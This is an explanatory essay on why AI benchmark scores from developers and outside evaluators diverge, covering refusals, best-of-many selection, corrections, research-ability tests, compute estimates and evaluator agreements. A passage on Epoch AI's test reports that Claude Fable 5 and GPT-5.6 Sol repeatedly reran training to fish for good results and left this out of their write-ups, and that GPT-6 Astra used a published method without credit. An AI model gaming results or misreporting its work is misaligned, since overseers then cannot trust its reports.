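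Safety filters also complicated outside testing of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt, and when they flagged one, the model either refused to answer or passed the question to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 fill in, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. The same change moved the model's score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points.

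Both science scores are correct. A scientist choosing a product needs to know about the refusals, but a safety assessor needs to know what the model could do if someone got past the filters. The Batch points out that outsiders could not test the less restricted version, Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. They therefore could not directly check Anthropic's ratings of the version that mattered most for safety.

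Outside tests may also stop too soon. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The models kept completing more steps as the institute let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). A tester who set a lower token limit would have reported less ability from the same model.

### The best of 27

Even under identical conditions, a developer can raise its published score by testing many versions and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the answer they prefer from two models without knowing which model wrote which. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings.

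A few developers could test unreleased models privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose a developer tests n variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ, because it depends on which users happened to vote. The expected value of the highest score is

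μ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If σ is 10 points, the expected gain from luck alone is as follows.

| Variants tested | m(n) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |

A 20-point lead means users would prefer the model about 53% of the time. This small advantage can change the order of models with similar scores. Going from one variant to five produces a larger gain than going from five to 27.

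In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. The best of 27 will score about 28 points above average. Half of that will be real and half luck, because real differences account for half of the variance.

The Arena replied that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that one company's choice to test more than another did not make the site unfair. This is a fair answer to a charge of favouritism, but the statistical bias remains. The Arena could remove most of it by ignoring the votes from private testing and counting only those cast after release. The model in the second example would then lose about 14 points on average and keep the 14 it had earned.

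New votes would not correct for tuning a model to the tastes of Arena users, because the model might keep its high score with new voters and still be no better at anything else. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies received much more of the site's data than others, and that even limited extra data could improve a model's results by up to 112%, in relative terms, on a test made from similar questions.

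### How large the gaps are

The size of the gap between a developer's score and an outside one varies enormously.

| Model and test | Developer's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 38.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The developer's figure is higher in all three cases, as one would expect if companies choose conditions that suit their models. But reporters are more likely to write about a large gap than a small one, so we can't tell from the first two cases what is typical. The third is a poor guide too, because two scores so close to 100% have almost no room to differ. ARC Prize's figure for Astra also came from a test under favourable conditions.

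Many tests of one model are better evidence than a single striking gap between a developer's result and an outside one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described as a huge advance in hacking ability. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests. The roughly 15 tests Epoch looked at largely supported Anthropic's claim of a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. In this case, an alarming claim that also advertised the product turned out to be mostly true, though this doesn't show that developers are usually right.

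### Mistakes on both sides

Some changes in published scores are corrections. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, its page listed a score of 87.8% on one test for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1. The page showed 78% three hours later and 83% the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI had also given journalists a draft that listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, but the published version listed 99.99%. The company said it always verified its results before publication and that such adjustments were normal.

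Anyone who copied the rival's score on the first afternoon could have been off by about five points in either direction, even if OpenAI acted in good faith. ARC Prize's outside measurement supported the corrected score for Astra over the draft score.

Anthropic has reported errors that made its models look worse. A bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once, so the company re-ran its tests of Opus 4.6. It had also marked some correct answers as wrong on a set of computer security challenges. Outside testers make mistakes too. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the statistical method behind its time horizons.

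Even honest corrections can bias results if people look for errors mainly when a result disappoints them. Suppose bugs raise a model's score as often as they lower it, but a company investigates only the low scores. It will fix the bugs that lowered scores and leave those that raised them, so the published scores will be too high on average even though every correction was right. Anthropic followed up only with staff who rated a model highly, which could have biased its results downward.

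### Outside tests of research ability

Outsiders can re-run puzzle and mathematics tests, but it is harder for them to check a developer's verdict that its model can't automate AI research. Anthropic arranged some outside testing before it concluded that Mythos Preview was below its research threshold. METR tested an early version for a limited period in March 2026. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

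That result was consistent with Anthropic's assessment but could not confirm it, because METR's tasks could not measure how far beyond 16 hours the model could go.

Epoch AI also tested Mythos Preview before release. Anthropic's system card describes an outside test of the model's research ability but doesn't name who ran it. The task was to rediscover the five insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also found that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

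The testers had little time, so the model might have done better with more. But it could quickly check whether an idea worked, which is often impossible in research. The test is most informative as a comparison between the two models. It showed a clear improvement, though on only one task, whereas about the same share of Anthropic's staff rated each model highly.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more demanding test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and no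 internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, which is the Arena problem on a smaller scale. By the same formula, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. A company that let models report on their own research would therefore need people to check each result.

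Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human-written paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based partly on the published one, which it did not credit. Even models that had learned the method did not match the original result, which suggests that ideas were hard to carry out as well as to think of.

The percentages probably exaggerate how far the models were behind a typical researcher. Owen and Bye compared the models with a successful, published method, and most human projects never produce anything as good. If ten researchers had received the same task and computing budget, many might also have scored close to zero. The experiment also covers only one invention. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce a first-rate new method on their own, which supports Anthropic's verdict that Fable 5 could not replace its research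 staff. Like the failures that Anthropic published, it is much weaker evidence of how much the models were speeding up that staff's work.

A Princeton project called CRUX reached a similar result with a different method. It gave AI agents two unpublished research questions to write papers on. The researchers who had worked on those questions judged the agents' papers and rejected both. MINT Research reports that the project's members recorded their predictions before the runs, so readers can compare them with the outcome. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of research ability are too narrow because they use tasks where success is easy to verify.

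Models do much better on such tasks. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives a model 24 hours and one graphics processor to compress a body of text as much as it can. Claude Fable 5.2 needed 1.2505 bits per byte of text, within 0.6% of the 1.2435 needed by a strong specialist program, at a cost of $443. Taken alone, this result would suggest that AI is close to matching human researchers, the opposite of what Epoch's would suggest. The two tests used different models and measured different parts of research.

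Developers' own research tests sometimes give models less time and computing power than outside tests do. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on a task of making a small language model train faster. Each run used eight processors for up to eight days. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's version of this test used one processor for less than a day. If a model keeps finding improvements after the first day, a short test will understate its ability, and a developer relying on it may wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold.

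### Outsiders' guesses about computing power

Outsiders who can't run a test have to rely on estimates, which have the same problems as other expert ratings. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power behind its models had typically been too high. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere at the time.

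An outsider can estimate the total from

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who guesses 40,000 chips will get about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above 10²⁶ rather than below it. The chip manufacturer provides the peak speed, but developers seldom publish the other numbers.

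It is also unclear what the total should include. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that initial training used 90% to 99% of the computing power when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of computing power for later training, generating artificial data and training one model from another's output. An outsider who left these out would usually guess too low, so such omissions can't explain why the estimates of Anthropic's total were too high.

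A more likely reason is that outsiders estimated the models' computing power from how good the models were. If better methods cut the computing power needed for the same ability to a third each year, then applying last year's relationship between ability and computing power to this year's model will overestimate its computing power by a factor of three. This explanation fits Kaplan's statement that better methods had been the main source of recent progress.

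The statement is probably right, because Kaplan had access to records that outsiders lacked. But it is a developer's report about itself, and it gives an upper limit for most models instead of a figure for each. Nobody outside the company can compare it with the training records, though an auditor given those records could quickly determine whether it is right.

Outsiders' estimates of ability have also exceeded later measurements. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The upper end of METR's later interval for the model was 55 hours. The 87-hour estimate may not be far wrong, because METR's tasks were unreliable in that range, but the measurement does not support a figure that high.

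### What evaluators agree to

Outsiders who want more than public access usually have to accept conditions. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A small team at METR saw internal documents. METR was free to point out any redactions and to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report.

METR's freedom to announce the review weakened the veto. If METR had announced the review and then published nothing, people would have had reason to ask why.

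Anthropic also saw METR's criticisms before publication. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft on 14 April, and published its review on 8 May. Sharing drafts helps a developer correct factual errors, but it also gives the developer time to revise the report under review. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the report as received and one that allowed for the expected changes, and recommended that people read the first.

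OpenAI's terms for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol were similar. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says none of its conclusions changed. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

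Letting developers veto publication can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews, of which 12 are favourable to the developers and eight are critical. If the developers block four of the critical reviews, 12 of the 16 published reviews will be favourable, which is 75% instead of 60%.

An outside evaluator can also depend on a developer for money. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* says that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Readers in November 2024 could not have known about the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. The funding did not stop Epoch from publishing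 a score for o3 far below OpenAI's.

Outside testers sometimes reject a developer's terms. ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept all prompts and answers from the model for 30 days, and testing would have meant handing over ARC Prize's secret questions. A missing result like this is not evidence about the model's ability. A missing time horizon from METR is not evidence either. METR has limited staff, and in May 2026 it listed Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not reported on. Missing results would be more informative if developers let evaluators announce each test when it began, because readers could then count the tests that never led to a publication.
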